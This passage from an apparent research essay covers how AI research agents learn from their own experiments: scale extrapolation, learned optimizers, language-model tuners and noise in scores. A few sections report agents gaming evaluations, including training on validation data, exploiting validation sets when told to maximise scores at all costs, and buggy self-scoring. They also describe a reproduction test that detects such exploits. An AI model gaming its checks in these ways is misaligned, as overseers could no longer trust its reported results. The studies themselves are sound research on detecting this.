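With *A* at 100 and *T* at 10, capability is 100. Raising *A* to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms. An agent restricted to *T* = 10 could not detect the improvement in algorithms.

Real progress is less extreme, since many algorithms help at every scale. The paper offers another explanation for the pattern Gundlach and colleagues found. Researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large models because they expected compute to keep growing. If so, researchers with a fixed amount of compute might have found more improvements that work at small scale.

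### Rewarding the trend

One remedy is to test each proposal at several sizes and reward the predicted gain at full scale. The smaller runs add little compute if the amount of data grows in proportion to the model, because halving a model's size then cuts its training compute to a quarter. Training models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters therefore takes only about 6% more compute than training the largest alone.

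The method takes a lot of compute because those models have to be tuned. Lourie and colleagues argue that small experiments often fail to predict larger ones because small models are unusually sensitive to their settings. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. When they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 combinations they could see one clearly, but it became accurate only with 256.

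Lourie and colleagues then used the method to test whether normalisation layers should come before or after the main computation in each part of a transformer, a question that took researchers about three years to settle. For the design that places them before, they trained 128 models at each of the three sizes, which took about as much compute as 136 runs at 134 million parameters. A proposer that learned from such measurements would therefore need more than a hundred times as much compute per real result as one that learned from single runs. μP could reduce the compute needed by carrying settings from one size to the next, but a new architecture or optimizer may need its own tuning.

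Even after this much work, the formula alone did not settle the question. When Lourie and colleagues let each design have its own value of *E*, the loss that remains with unlimited compute, placing the layers after the computation eventually came out ahead, but placing them before stayed ahead when the two designs shared one value. The researchers favoured placing them before because it was easier to tune and did better at the sizes they had tested. A trend-based reward would have to build in such a choice beforehand.

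Extrapolation also magnifies errors. Suppose an agent measures a speed-up at 1 and 10 units of compute, then extends the trend to a million. If one measurement is 5% too high and the other 5% too low, the prediction will be wrong by a factor of about 1.7. A change with a true speed-up of 1.1 at every size could appear to give anything from 0.64 to 1.9. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting trends to their data, and none was better for choosing training data than a ranking at a single size that used the same compute.

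A cheaper approach is to base the reward for most proposals on runs at one small model size and test a few of the most promising on a larger model. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues that some larger runs are necessary because small models alone cannot show whether their results hold at scale. A model four times as large costs about 16 times as much to train, so testing one proposal in a hundred at that size would add about 16% to the cost of the experiments. Some of the real runs that correct LM2LM's predictor could use larger models.

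### Learning which findings scale

An agent might also learn to predict which gains will hold at larger scale. It would need records of the same change tested at several scales, with the model size, training length, data and tuning effort for each run. The study of the image-classification agent recommends recording the conditions behind each finding and rechecking the most important findings when those conditions change.

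Some failures seem predictable from their causes. The normalisation change that broke down at 3 billion parameters placed some layers in positions that researchers already knew could make deep networks unstable. Wen, Dang and colleagues preserved more of Muon's advantage by changing how training controls the size of the weights. An agent that learned why changes worked or failed, as well as which ones did, might be able to apply the lesson to a change it had never seen.

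Lin et al. and Wang et al. found that language models can use experimental records from other settings, but their models were too small to show whether this works at frontier scale. A direct test would give a predictor records from small models and have it rank the same changes on larger ones. The predictor would have to do better than assuming the ranking stays the same. The *DataDecide* models would allow such a test for changes to training data, on models of up to 1 billion parameters.

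Records from the largest models will remain scarce. Developers usually change many things at once from one such model to the next, so they cannot tell from the new model's final loss which changes helped.

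## What do learned optimizers and hyperparameter search show about transfer?

Systems that learn from past training runs help most on new tasks that resemble the old ones. Researchers have tested this for about a decade with systems much simpler than a research agent. Google's VeLO, which took the most compute to train, trained small models very quickly but did worse than ordinary methods on large ones. Newer systems transfer much further after far less training, mainly because their designers built in rules that hold at any model size.

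Some of these systems choose hyperparameters, the settings normally fixed before training starts, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of layers. Others compute the changes to a network's weights at every step. Both kinds use many earlier training runs to get better at training models, which researchers call meta-learning. What a system has learned from those runs serves as its prior, its starting assumptions before it has any results from the new task.

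### Starting a search with expectations

Bayesian optimization is a standard way to choose hyperparameters when each trial takes a lot of time or compute. The tuner predicts the loss for every possible setting and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A rule called an acquisition function uses both numbers to pick the next trial, and the tuner revises its predictions after each result. Without results from similar tasks, it has to use its first trials to find out roughly which settings work.

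The invented example below shows how a prior from earlier tasks can affect a search for a learning rate. For each rate, the tuner predicts the average loss from those tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The lowest plausible loss for a rate is two standard deviations below its predicted loss. The tuner always tries the rate where this value is lowest, and stops when no untried rate could plausibly beat the best result so far.

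| Learning rate | Expected loss | Lowest plausible loss | Actual loss, similar task | Actual loss, dissimilar task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3.30 | 3.20 | 3.28 | 3.05 |
| 0.0003 | 3.20 | 3.10 | 3.22 | 3.25 |
| 0.001 | 3.10 | 3.00 | 3.08 | 3.40 |
| 0.003 | 3.00 | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.60 |
| 0.01 | 3.15 | 3.05 | 3.16 | 3.90 |

On the similar task, the tuner tries 0.003, gets 2.99 and stops after one trial. On the dissimilar task, it tries 0.003, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.0003 before it reaches the best rate, 0.0001. Someone trying the rates in random order would reach the best one after three trials on average, so the prior saves two trials on the first task and adds two on the second. If 0.0003 had scored 3.19, the tuner would have stopped there and never tried the best rate.

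Real tuners often use a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which each result also changes the predictions for nearby settings. If the predictions for all settings are equally uncertain, a prediction changes by the difference between the actual and expected result, multiplied by the correlation between the two settings. Suppose the correlation between 0.003 and 0.001 is 0.8. On the dissimilar task, the first result is 0.60 worse than expected, so the expected loss at 0.001 rises by 0.48, to 3.58. The tuner can then stop testing that region sooner.

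*Pre-trained Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Optimization* (2021) presents HyperBO, which learns the Gaussian process from earlier tasks instead of having a person specify it. According to *HyperBO+* (Fan and Han, 2022), such methods typically assume that every task has the same hyperparameters with the same ranges. Under that assumption, results from tuning a learning rate and a batch size couldn't help someone who also wanted to tune the number of layers. HyperBO+ learns a more general prior, and it found better settings than rival methods in search spaces that were new to it.

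OptFormer replaces the Gaussian process with a transformer trained on records from Vizier, Google's tuning service. Vizier is a rich source of experience because it is the default tuning service across Google and has tuned systems for thousands of users (Song, Perel and colleagues, *Open Source Vizier*, 2022). *Multi-step Planning for Automated Hyperparameter Optimization with OptFormer* (2022) extends the method to plan several trials ahead. *OmniPred* (2024) uses Vizier records to train a language model that predicts a trial's result from its settings, an early, narrow form of research world model. The paper also notes that many industries hold large collections of such results but rarely release them.

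Prior-fitted networks need no real records at all. Researchers write down a distribution of plausible tasks, generate many artificial datasets from it, and train a transformer to predict a hidden result in each dataset from the others. *In-Context Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024) gives the aim as

*q*(*x*, *D*) ≈ P(*y* | *x*, *D*),

where *D* is the set of trials so far, *x* is a new setting, *y* is its unknown result and *q* is the network's prediction. On a real task, the network reads the trials and makes its prediction in one pass, without changing its weights. Müller, Feurer and colleagues (2023), in *PFNs4BO*, used these networks for Bayesian optimization and tested them on three collections of tuning problems. *α-PFN* (2026) uses one to speed up entropy search, which picks the trial expected to reveal most about where the best setting lies.

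A prior-fitted network therefore learns to update a prior from results, but its designers choose that prior. Artificial data are easy to generate, but the network will be poorly suited to a real task that the designers' distribution doesn't cover.

### Replacing the update rule

A learned optimizer makes a lower-level decision. In the simplest hand-written rule, each training step changes a weight *w* according to

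*w*_new = *w* − *α* × *g*,

where *g* is the gradient (how the loss would change with that weight) and *α* is the learning rate. A learned optimizer replaces *α* × *g* with the output of a small neural network, which receives the gradient and other information, such as averages of recent gradients. The same small network handles every weight, so it can work on models of any size.

Learning the rule requires two nested loops. In the inner loop, the optimizer trains a model and records its final loss. In the outer loop, a learning algorithm changes the optimizer's parameters, *θ*, to lower that loss. It can do this by picking a small random change *ε* and training one model with *θ* + *ε* and another with *θ* − *ε*. If the first model ends with a loss of 2.10 and the second with 2.14, the algorithm moves *θ* slightly in the direction of *ε*. Each comparison takes two training runs and gives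 only a noisy estimate of which way to move *θ*, so the outer loop needs a huge number of runs.

Early learned optimizers transferred poorly. *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize* (2017) mentions an earlier attempt in which optimizers trained on networks with one activation function, the simple operation applied to each unit's output, failed on networks with another. *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers* (2022) found generally poor transfer to new tasks, and noted that hand-designed optimizers can also fit one task too closely. *A Generalizable Approach to Learning Optimizers* (2021) had more success by learning only how to adjust the hyperparameters of existing optimizers during training. Its method was trained on problems that took 170 GPU-seconds on average and still worked on models that took up to 300 GPU-days.

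### VeLO's gains and failures

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to achieve transfer by training a learned optimizer on a wide range of tasks. They generated the tasks by randomly combining network types, datasets and design choices, and used about 4,000 TPU-months of compute (a TPU is Google's AI chip). Each update to the optimizer used 10,000 to 40,000 tasks. They sampled quick tasks more often than slow ones to save compute.

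In its first test, on 83 small tasks similar to those it had learned from, VeLO trained every model faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate. On about half the tasks, Adam would have needed more than four times as many steps to reach the same loss. Without any tuning, a single VeLO run also beat the best of 1,000 runs of another standard optimizer, each with different settings, on more than 85% of the tasks.

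VeLO's advantage disappeared on models above about 500 million parameters. Only a few of its training tasks involved models even 5% of that size. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, training was unstable and VeLO did worse than an untuned standard optimizer. VeLO also got worse as runs approached and passed 200,000 steps, the longest it had trained on. In one reinforcement-learning test, a simulated four-legged robot trained with VeLO learned only to stand still.

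Unfamiliar subject matter was often less of a problem than larger scale. VeLO matched or beat tuned optimizers on object detection and on networks that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs, although it had trained on neither. A new kind of problem could therefore be more like an optimizer's training problems than a familiar problem a hundred times larger.

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) independently tested VeLO on four tasks from MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks. They measured how long each optimizer took to reach a target result, using default settings for VeLO's rivals. Adam reached the training target within the time limit on all four tasks, and VeLO on only one. On data held back from training, VeLO reached the target on three tasks and Adam on one. Rezk and colleagues suspect that VeLO's slower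 progress protected it from overfitting, which had begun to affect the other optimizers on several tasks.

They also disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. The user has to tell VeLO in advance how many steps a run will take, and that number affects how it trains. When they lowered the number by 25%, VeLO reached the training target on an ad-click prediction task that it had previously failed, but missed the target on a molecular task that it had previously passed.

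Metz and colleagues had reported better results on MLCommons tasks, where VeLO matched or beat a tuned Adam on five of six. Rezk and colleagues compared VeLO with more optimizers and think Adam's default schedule may have been better than the tuned one. They also argue that the 83 tasks were too similar to VeLO's training tasks to show that it works generally. Tests of research agents could have the same flaw if the new problems are only small variations on the ones the agents learned from.

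### Better transfer from less training

*μLO* (Thérien, Joseph and colleagues, 2024) addressed model size directly by combining learned optimizers with maximal-update parametrization, which keeps the effect of each update stable as a network widens. The optimizers were trained on simple image classifiers and transferred to wider networks much better than optimizers trained without the method on the same compute budget. They also performed better on networks five times as deep and runs 25 times as long as those in training, although the theory covers only width.

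Varied training still helped. An optimizer trained on networks of three widths did better on large networks than one trained on a single width. It also did better on longer runs, even though both were trained on runs of the same length.

Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, reduced the optimizer's training to 4.5 GPU-hours. They trained it on four tasks of classifying 8-by-8-pixel images, yet it remained stable and was competitive with a tuned AdamW on a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, about a million times larger than the models it had been trained on. On a 124-million-parameter model, the best version finished with a loss of 3.3559, practically the same as Muon's 3.3564.

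Much of this transfer comes from choices that Moudgil and colleagues made by hand. In Celo2, the learned network chooses only the direction of each update, and the user tunes its size. An earlier version, *Celo* (2025), also learned the schedule for the size, and they report that it failed on large tasks. Celo2 also uses a step from Muon to rebalance each update, and AdamW for some of the weights.

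In a simpler version of Celo2, putting every update on the same scale reduced the loss of a 30-million-parameter language model from 3.96 to 3.81. Randomly rescaling the weights of the practice models had an even larger effect, as the loss was 4.42 without it. The rescaling created new tasks from the same four tasks, which exposed the optimizer to a wider range of gradients with almost no extra computation.

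Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, looked at why learned optimizers fail on long runs. Practice runs normally start from random weights, so an optimizer gets plenty of practice at the early steps and little at the later ones. Huang and colleagues saved partly trained models and often restarted from those. This made learning unstable at first, so the optimizer began by imitating AdamW or Muon. The objective at each stage was

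(1 − *a*) × imitation error + *a* × training loss,

with *a* rising from 0 to 1. The optimizer thus started from a human design and ended by learning only from results. In under seven H100-hours of training, the method produced an optimizer that beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, Muon was ahead again.

*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) reports an even larger extension in run length. Its optimizer learned on runs of 160 steps and successfully trained language models for 100,000 steps.

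Hand-designed optimizers have improved too. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced AlgoPerf, the MLCommons benchmark that Rezk and colleagues drew on. It measures how long a method takes to reach a set result on several tasks with the same hardware. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025) analyses a competition based on AlgoPerf that added held-out variations of the tasks. Hand-designed methods won both categories. Distributed Shampoo won the one where entrants could tune their methods, and Schedule-Free AdamW won the one where methods had to tune themselves, an ability that had been one of VeLO's main attractions.

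### Language models against classical tuners

Language models bring a different kind of prior to hyperparameter search because they were trained on a lot of text about how people train networks. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared language models with classical tuners on Karpathy's autoresearch task. Each method had 24 hours of GPU time to improve a model with about 50 million parameters, using five-minute trials. Most methods could change only 14 hyperparameters, but some language models could rewrite the whole training script. The starting recipe scored about 0.991 bits per byte.

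| Method | Best score, bits per byte (average of three runs) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of CMA-ES and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 17% |
| TPE (classical) | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, rewriting the script | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES (classical) | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, rewriting the script | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, 14 hyperparameters | 0.9904 | 1% |

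TPE and CMA-ES started with no information about language models. TPE models which settings the good trials have in common, and CMA-ES shifts a bell-shaped distribution over the settings towards those that score well. Qwen3.5-27B barely improved on the starting recipe when it chose among the same settings, because it soon tried only a narrow range of them. Two other methods that relied on Qwen ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of their trials, about as often as random search, even though the model could read the record of earlier failures.

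In the hybrid, CMA-ES proposes settings for every trial. On 30% of trials, the language model receives the proposal and CMA-ES's internal state, and can change the settings. On one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and a form of attention that uses a lot of memory. The language model changed the batch size to 64, which suits the hardware better, and chose a form of attention that uses less memory. The result was the best so far in that run. In tests with two Qwen models, raising the language model's share of trials to 80% made the hybrid worse than CMA-ES alone.

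The study covers one task with three runs per method, and the gap between TPE and Opus 4.6 is far smaller than the variation between runs. Newer models may do better than Opus 4.6. None of the classical tuners had a prior from earlier tasks, so the study doesn't compare a language model's general knowledge with meta-learned experience. Hyperparameters are only part of what a research agent can change. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) argues that agents would offer little beyond classical tools if they only adjusted numbers within a fixed design.

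### Does the lesson apply to research agents?

Results from the older systems suggest that transfer depends on how similar the tasks are, but it isn't always obvious which similarities matter. An optimizer trained on tiny images worked on web text, a very different kind of data, once its designers had removed differences in scale. VeLO's training included transformers, but it still failed on large ones. This gives research agents another reason to record the model size and other conditions behind each finding.

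Training on a broad range of tasks takes a lot of compute when it requires more and larger training runs. VeLO used 4,000 TPU-months but still trained on too few large models, because those took the most compute to include. Celo2 shows that good design can replace much of that compute. However, its designers knew which differences to remove, because much is known mathematically about how updates should scale with a network's width. Nobody has comparable rules for deciding which research ideas will carry over.

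Supporters of research agents can reply that language models start with general knowledge that VeLO and HyperBO lacked. A Gaussian process uses only numbers and needs enough trials to detect that batch size and learning rate are related. A language model can read why two settings differ, even if they share no hyperparameters. The Nanochat test by Wang and colleagues fits this reply, because past records misled a simple statistical method but improved a language model's predictions. LM2LM's success on a model family it had not trained on also fits, although that family consisted of small language models much like the others.

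Stronger support for the reply would come from giving the same experimental records to a language model and to a tuner with a learned prior, then testing both on tasks increasingly unlike the recorded ones. The tasks could move from a new dataset to a new type of network and then to a model a hundred times larger. Each system would also have to be tested without the records, because the language model could win on general knowledge alone. The test tasks would have to be newer than the language model's training data, so that it could not recall published results. If the reply is right, the benefit of the records will shrink more slowly for the language model than for the tuner as the tasks become less similar.

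## When does experience teach the wrong lesson?

Experience misleads an agent when luck or an unfair comparison decides a result and nobody repeats the test. The agent can record a useless change as an improvement because it scored well once, and may never retry a good method that scored badly once. Better scoring prevents much of the damage. Repeating experiments prevents more, but it takes compute, and one of the strongest current models rarely does it.

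### Conditions for reliable intuition

*Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, describes when an experienced person's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had studied how intuition fails and Klein had studied experts whose intuition works, such as firefighters, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the person must have enough practice and prompt feedback to learn those cues.

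A burning building usually shows signs of weakness before it collapses, so an experienced fire commander can learn to recognise them. Long-range political forecasting offers no such cues, and experts do no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. An environment can be regular even when individual outcomes are uncertain, as in poker, where players lose many good bets but skill shows over enough hands. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because a false one feels the same.

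Some environments reward wrong beliefs. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected them. An agent can make a similar mistake if it tunes only the method it expects to win, as in the comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. The log then appears to confirm the agent's judgment.

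By these standards, agents learn well from short, precisely scored training runs when a change has a large effect, but poorly when the effect is smaller than the random variation between runs. Choosing a research direction fails the second condition because feedback is slow and sparse.

### Superstitious learning

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes the same problem in companies under the name "superstitious learning", in which people feel strongly that they have learned something but have misunderstood how their actions affected the outcome. This happens easily when the outcome hardly depends on the action. A company in a boom succeeds whatever it does, and becomes attached to the habits it had at the time. Targets that quickly adjust to recent performance have a similar effect, because they stay so close to performance that whether a company meets them is almost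 a matter of chance.

A research agent is in this position when it tests changes that have no effect. Suppose the scores of identical training runs have a standard deviation of σ, and the agent tests each change once. The table gives averages.

| Useless changes tested | Apparent gain of the best one | Its gain in a fresh run | Changes adopted by a keep-if-better loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.9σ | 0 | 2.6 |
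| 100 | 2.5σ | 0 | 4.2 |

The last column describes a loop like Karpathy's autoresearch. If none of the changes has any effect, the second score has a one-in-two chance of being the best yet, the third a one-in-three chance, and so on. For 20 changes, these chances add up to 2.6, so the agent's log will contain, on average, two or three "improvements" that did nothing.

The lucky score also leads the agent to reject real improvements. Once the best recorded score is 1.9σ better than the recipe's true performance, a change with a true gain of σ will beat it less than one time in five. Levitt and March warn that organisations making small, frequent changes tend to drift at random, because they alter the situation before they understand it.

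If the reference run's loss is too high by σ because of chance, every change the agent compares with it will appear to gain an extra σ. This shared error remains in a written memory of the results, but reinforcement learning removes it if the update subtracts the average reward of each group of proposals. Even then, if all the proposals in a group are equally useless, the update still reinforces those that scored above average by chance.

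If a run's random starting weights happen to suit the task, the finished model really is better, and anyone who only wants that model can use it. But an agent that mistakenly credits the training recipe can do well in one competition while learning things that will mislead it in the next.

### Good methods that never get a second chance

Bad luck misleads a learner for longer than good luck does. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as information restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too. A learner repeats actions that went well, so further trials will reveal that it has overestimated a method, but a learner that underestimates a method stops using it and never discovers the error.

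Suppose one method always gains 0.010, while another gains 0.030 half the time and nothing the other half. The variable method is better, with an average of 0.015. An agent uses it until its average falls below 0.010, then switches to the reliable method for good. Half the time, the first trial gains nothing and the agent switches at once. Otherwise the variable method starts 0.020 ahead, and each later failure costs it 0.010 of that lead. It has to lose a net 0.010 three times before it falls behind. If *q* is the probability of ever losing a net 0.010, then

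*q* = 1/2 + *q*³/2,

which gives *q* = 0.618. The agent therefore abandons the better method 62% of the time, and its own records seem to justify the decision.

Trying the method occasionally doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extends the theory to learners who keep using an option that seems inferior, but less often. Their beliefs are still biased because they gather less of the evidence that could correct an underestimate.

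An agent can fall into a competency trap even if every measurement is perfect. Levitt and March note that people get better at whatever they practise, so a familiar method may beat a superior one that they have hardly used. Suppose an agent's well-tuned method scores 75. A new method scores 60 on its first project and would gain 5 points with each further project, up to 90. It would match the old method on the fourth project, but an agent that compares the two after the first will drop it. Rerunning the comparison with new random seeds would lead the agent to the same mistake.

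Levitt and March give the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine as examples of traps. The risk of a trap rises when a learner switches quickly between alternatives and falls when it quickly masters a new one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have fallen into one in the continual-research test, where it followed its cards to an early solution and finished behind a copy that had explored more widely.

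Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, argue that learning tends to make organisations overlook the long run, the wider system and their own failures. As people settle into work they are good at, they fail less often and then overestimate their chances in unfamiliar work. A research agent could make the same mistake when learning from its own log. A high success rate from hundreds of small adjustments to a familiar recipe is weak evidence of how often a new architecture will work.

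### What research agents do with noisy scores

In the TasteVal transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, human experts handled noise better than models did. In the strongest human attempts, the researcher used the first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than this variation.

Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), but it scored about as well as the best human attempts or better. Skipping these repeats doesn't lower a TasteVal score much, because the scoring adds little noise and the grade depends on the final submission, not on the Researcher's beliefs about why it worked. The same habit could do more harm if an agent carried its conclusions into later projects.

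Jaffe and Sherburn measured the random variation in their forecasting test by rerunning 24 experiments nine times each with new seeds. The variation was about a fifth of the typical change between consecutive scores. One run is therefore enough to detect a large improvement, but a small one late in a project could easily be luck. The real variation is greater, because the estimate leaves out differences in how the Coder might implement the same description.

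Noise did more obvious harm on MLE-bench, a benchmark made from Kaggle competitions. Agents there choose a solution by its score on validation data, but they are judged on hidden test data. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which choosing the final solution by its test score would have raised the share of attempts that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Longer searches could also make the test results worse.

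The earlier work attributed the decline to overfitting, meaning that the agents had tailored their solutions to quirks of the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected instead that the measurements were unreliable. The agents had been splitting the data themselves and reporting their own scores, so a solution could win through a lucky split. In the new system, the researchers split the data once, hid the answers and had a separate program score every solution. They also kept some data out of the search and used it to choose the final submission.

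They tested the system with Gemini 3.0 Pro on 30 competitions. The table gives its average position on the human leaderboards, where 100 is first place.

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system, eight GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents score themselves | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Eight workers that share nothing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| One GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

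With reliable scoring, the system kept improving for three days. Choosing the final solution with the untouched data worked only slightly better than choosing it with the data that guided the search. Overfitting should have produced a large difference, so this is good evidence against it. The comparison doesn't show whether the fixed split, the hidden answers or the separate scoring program helped most.

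Ordinary noise would probably slow a search without making its solutions worse, because a higher score would still usually mean a better solution. A decline suggests that a few scores were wildly wrong. Hambardzumyan and colleagues saw bugs in the agents' evaluation code that produced perfect scores on any data. After such a score, no correctly scored solution can look like an improvement, so the search can't learn from further results.

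*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) also found little overfitting under normal conditions. A Claude agent searched for good models on eight datasets, ranging from census records to language modelling, and saw only the models' validation scores. Another agent then summarised the winning strategy in a few dozen tokens. A fresh agent had to rebuild the model from the summary and the training data, without seeing the validation data or the original code.

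Summaries of 32 tokens were enough to reproduce most of the performance. For one language model, 16 tokens were enough, and results became much worse only at eight, when the summary left out details such as the batch size. A summary that short has little room for quirks of the validation data, so most of the gains must have come from choices that work more generally.

When Bertran and colleagues gave the agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Fresh agents given a short summary could not reproduce these gains. A test that treated failure to reproduce as a sign of cheating identified every exploiting checkpoint and wrongly flagged 9% of the honest ones.

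Jaffe and Sherburn checked for this kind of exploitation with an AI auditor and confirmed its findings by hand. They found none in the official submissions of Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.0. Across all models, the most common violation was training on the validation data, which accounted for a third of invalid submissions. Jaffe and Sherburn had written the prompts and tasks to discourage cheating, so it may be more common in other settings. An exploit does lasting harm to an agent that learns from its results, because training rewards the false gain as it would reward a discovery.

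### Repeating the experiment

The simplest way to reduce the effect of luck is to repeat the experiment, but detecting small gains this way takes many runs. If a single run has a standard deviation of σ, the average of *n* runs has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*. For a true gain of σ to equal two standard errors, an agent needs eight runs of the old recipe and eight of the new one. At LM2LM's average of $196 per run, one such comparison costs about $3,100. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. A ten-day experiment that costs $34 million is too expensive to repeat this many times.

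An agent can save most of the compute by repeating only the promising experiments. It could test 20 changes once, rerun the best three four times each, and judge them only by the reruns. This takes 32 runs, compared with 100 for running every change five times. If all 20 changes are useless, the best of the three will appear to gain about 0.4σ on average, instead of 1.9σ. However, a good change with an unlucky first run still won't be rerun.

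New seeds can't reveal luck in the choice of validation data, since every rerun uses the same data. Bertran and colleagues tested a way to limit this problem by telling the agent only whether each model beat the previous best. If *N* is the number of feedback histories the agent could have seen, *n* is the number of validation examples and *δ* is the accepted chance of error, then a model's true accuracy should lie within

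√(ln(2*N*/*δ*) / 2*n*)

of its measured accuracy. Less feedback means fewer possible histories and a tighter guarantee. With 5,000 examples and up to 50 models, the margin is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. The agents did at least as well with this minimal feedback as with full scores. However, the guarantee covers the particular model, so it doesn't show that the same recipe would work again with another seed.

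### Correcting the estimate

An agent can also discount a surprising result without running anything. Suppose the true gains of similar changes have an average of *m* and a standard deviation of *τ*. The best estimate of a change's true gain, after one measurement of *g*, is

*m* + (*g* − *m*) × *τ*² / (*τ*² + σ²),

if both the true gains and the noise follow a bell curve. Suppose similar changes lose 0.004 on average, and both *τ* and σ are also 0.004. A measured gain of 0.003 then becomes an estimated loss of 0.0005, so a change that appeared to help probably didn't. If σ is only 0.002, the estimate is a gain of 0.0016.

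This method, called shrinkage, needs no extra correction for picking the best of many results, as long as *m* and *τ* are right. But if the agent measured all the changes equally well and expected the same of each, shrinkage lowers their estimates without changing their order, so the agent is less confident in the winner but still picks the same one.

Shrinkage also depends on keeping failures in the record. If the agent saves only its successes, it will think similar changes usually help and won't discount the next lucky result enough. But recording a failure after one run can create a hot stove effect, where later agents may never try the method again. Each entry should therefore include the number of runs, the variation between them and how much tuning the method received. If a method failed once, on default settings, by less than the usual variation, a later agent has reason to try it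 again.

### Predicting first and exploring on purpose

Writing down a prediction makes it much harder to reinterpret a result afterwards. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* describes an agent that studies navigation in simulated four-legged robots. The agent stores each prediction with its outcome on a card that nobody can alter, so it cannot later rewrite a failed hypothesis to fit the result. The system rejected one of its own hypotheses and found a previously overlooked bottleneck in the project. It also relied on a separate component that held the user's research preferences, so these results may not be due to the card alone.

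Predictions also help with noise. If an agent picks one of 20 useless changes in advance, that change will gain nothing on average, but if it picks the top scorer after seeing the results, that change will appear to gain 1.9σ on average. A result far from the prediction may come from a bug or a lucky run, so reruns are most useful there. Predictions don't help if the agent's scoring is wrong in a way that matches its expectations, as with the typhoid doctor.

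Deliberate exploration reduces errors that rerunning the winner would miss. In the hot-stove example, an agent that had to try the variable method four times before deciding would reject it 31% of the time, compared with 14% after eight trials. The extra trials use compute even when the method is bad, so they make most sense for methods with variable results and a large possible gain. To escape a competency trap, the agent must also spend time tuning the new method, since a fixed number of quick trials would only show that it starts out worse.

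In FML-bench, Zou and colleagues found no measurable benefit from varied solutions, but agents did better when they explored in a consistent direction. The study shows only a correlation, but it fits the idea that a new method needs sustained effort before it can be compared fairly.

### Does pooling records correct mistakes or spread them?

Pooling results averages out errors when copies of an agent test the same claim independently and report every result. If 100 copies each test a useless change once, the typical error in their average is a tenth of that in a single test. But if they report only gains above 2σ, about two of them will report a success, and an agent that reads the shared library will find two apparently independent confirmations that the change works.

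Copies also share sources of error, including the same scoring program, validation data, reference run and habits of interpretation. If *ρ* is the correlation between the errors of any two copies, the variance of the average of *n* results is

σ² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

With a correlation of 0.2, the average of a thousand copies is no more accurate than the average of five independent tests. Levitt and March saw the same problem in organisations that learn from each other. These organisations tend to overestimate how much experience lies behind a shared belief, and part of what they hear is their own knowledge repeated back to them. In LM2LM's random-selection variant, one lucky record spread a harmful change to half the proposals for a family of models.

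In experiments by Hambardzumyan and colleagues, eight workers that built on each other's solutions scored 76.0 after 72 hours, while eight that shared nothing scored 65.2, hardly better than a system with one GPU. But when the agents scored themselves, eight workers that shared their solutions reached only 56.3. Sharing unreliable results may be worse than sharing nothing, although the margins of error are wide and the two versions also differed in how they measured success.

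Copies of an agent can interfere with each other's learning even if every score is accurate. Levinthal and March note that several parts of an organisation struggle to learn at the same time in a noisy environment, because each part's results depend on what the others are changing. If one copy changes the training data while another changes the optimizer in the same recipe, neither can tell which change affected the score. Organisations often separate departments so that each can see the effects of its own actions. Research agents could do the same by giving each copy a fixed version of the recipe and testing combinations of their changes later.

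A developer can give a fresh copy of an agent only a short description of a claimed improvement, as Bertran and colleagues did, and have it test the claim with new seeds and new data. Human colleagues lack this advantage because they can't forget a result they have heard. The fresh copy is still the same model, so it may repeat a mistake that comes from the model itself. A different model, or a scoring program that someone else wrote, would make the check more independent.

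## Can human overseers follow judgment that an agent learned for itself?

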